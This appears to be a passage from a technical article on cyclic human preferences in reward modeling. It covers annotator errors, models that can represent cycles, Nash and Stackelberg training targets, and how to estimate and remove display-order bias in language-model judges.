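The six choices among A, B, C and D could also come from an annotator who made no errors. Suppose A contains three factual mistakes, B two, C one and D none, but A is the best written, followed by B, C and D. An annotator who ignores differences of one or two mistakes will judge five of the pairs by style and choose D over A for its accuracy, which gives the six choices in the example. Deleting the choice of D over A removes the only one based on accuracy, and A, the response with the most mistakes, then gets the highest reward.

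Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may discard valid preferences when cycles are real. They suggest looking for patterns that recur across many samples. If the annotator is still available, asking them to compare D and A again is more direct. With an error rate of 20%, if the annotator chose D again, the chance that the first choice was an error would fall from 65% to 32%.

### Models that can represent a cycle

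Instead of deleting cycles, a developer can use a model that doesn't rule them out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, start from an existing design called the general preference model. It describes each response by a list of numbers and calculates the strength of a preference from both lists. In the simplest version, with two numbers per response, each response is a point on a circle, and

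strength of A over B = k × sin(angle of B − angle of A)

The logistic function then turns the strength into a probability. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, and k is 2, the strengths for A over B, B over C and C over A are all 1.73, so the model gives each of these choices a probability of 85%.

The circle has a weakness, though. A response beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, and A, B and C don't fit into any half-circle. The model therefore has no place for a fourth response that beats all three, such as a correct answer alongside three flawed ones. Longer lists of numbers can make room for one, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for a list of any fixed length, some cycles leave no room. Their solution is to add ordinary scores:

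strength of A over B = s(A) − s(B) + cyclic part

If the cyclic part never exceeds 2 in either direction, a response that scores 3 points higher than the others will beat each of them at least 73% of the time.

An annotator's choices can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the cyclic part adds 0.8 to A over B, B over C and C over A. The strengths are then 1.8 for A over B, 1.8 for B over C and 1.2 for A over C. The annotator still usually prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, though the cyclic part makes the choice of A over C less certain than the scores alone would predict.

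Huang and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than both a Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and highlight a gain of 1.23% for a model with 2 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that representing cycles helps. Apart from its section on ties, each item in RewardBench 2 has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so the correct verdicts contain no cycles. The gain may instead have come from the extra numbers making the model more flexible.

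### What to aim for when nothing is best

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response to train a model towards. Researchers who use general preference models often aim for a Nash equilibrium instead, which here means a mixture of responses that no other response beats more than half the time.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work this out for three groups of annotators with different rankings. The same mathematics applies to the single annotator who ranks the responses A > B > C for accuracy, B > C > A for clarity and C > A > B for brevity. Suppose this annotator now uses the three criteria 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The annotator then chooses A over B 65% of the time, B over C 75% and C over A 60%. The equilibrium is

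- A: 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 50%
- B: 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 20%
- C: 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 30%

Each of the three responses wins exactly half the time against this mixture. If the preference model has learned all three probabilities correctly, the result doesn't depend on which pairs the developer collected, as it does in ordinary reward training. The drawback is that users who ask the same question twice may get different answers.

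Pásztor and colleagues propose avoiding this randomness by training a leader, which answers first, and a follower, which sees that answer and is trained to improve on it. In the example, the leader always gives A, because even the strongest rival to A beats it only 60% of the time. The follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A, so a user who keeps asking for another answer will see all three. In their experiments with language models, the follower's answers beat those from both ordinary reward training and Nash training, while the leader did about as well as Nash training.

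### A value or an artefact?

Whether a model should reproduce a cycle depends on what caused it. Someone who sometimes wants accuracy and sometimes brevity has real reasons for both choices, and a mixture or a follower may serve them well. But users can also say which they want, and scoring each criterion separately would let the language model act on that.

However, a Nash equilibrium probably isn't what the annotator who overlooked small mistakes wants, even though it faithfully represents that annotator's choices. The choices among the three responses about the tides formed a perfect cycle, so the equilibrium would give each response a third of the time, including the one with the most mistakes. Tversky's participant who saw the record of a cycle thought it must be a mistake.

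A cyclic part can also absorb effects unrelated to the responses. The models described by Huang and colleagues assume that swapping the two responses exactly reverses the preference, so they have no term for display order. If display order caused a cycle in the labels, the model would attribute the cycle to the text. Before fitting a cycle, a developer should check that it recurs when the sides are swapped and that the annotator still endorses it after seeing all three choices together.

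An ordinary reward model is often enough, because Xiao and colleagues' result guarantees that a response that beats all the others still gets the highest score. When every pair has exactly one label, responses with more wins get higher scores. Among four responses, one that beats all the others has three wins, and the others can have at most two.

This guarantee can fail when there are several labels per pair. Suppose an annotator compares each pair ten times, choosing A over B six times, A over C six times and B over C all ten times. A beats both B and C in most comparisons but has only 12 wins to B's 14, so the reward model ranks B first. Xiao and colleagues fix this by taking the majority verdict for each pair before training, which gives A two wins, B one and C none. The problem can arise when developers repeat comparisons to measure error rates and then train on the repeats. The guarantee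 also requires a label for every pair, which most datasets don't have.

### Estimating a judge's position effect and removing it

A model can include a separate term for display order, so that the effect of order isn't attributed to the scores or to a cyclic part. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds the order term b to the Bradley-Terry model, estimates it separately for each language-model judge, and ranks the responses by the scores alone. Unlike randomizing the sides, fitting b along with the scores doesn't shrink the estimated differences between responses.

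Cai and colleagues also prove when b can be estimated. It can't be if the developer compares only two models and always shows the same one second, but showing some pairs in both orders solves the problem.

In principle, the position effect b can be estimated even if every pair appears in only one order. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and chooses the first response 60% of the time in each pair. Scores alone can't produce this cycle, so the model fits it with a position effect of b = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But a judge with a real cyclic preference and no position effect could give the same answers. Only reversing the order of the pairs would distinguish the two, by showing whether the judge still favors the first response or favors the same response as before.

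Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 language models, showing every pair in both orders. They then kept mostly one order, with only 5% of the pairs swapped, and tested how well the combined verdicts of five order-sensitive judges predicted human choices. A model that ignored display order predicted much less accurately, while DIAL remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

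DIAL uses a smaller set of human comparisons to bring the judges' scores closer to people's preferences, but it has no order term for the human annotators. Adding one for each annotator would be simple, but 200 comparisons from one annotator could reveal only strong position effects. A single order term b per annotator would also miss effects that change direction between tasks.
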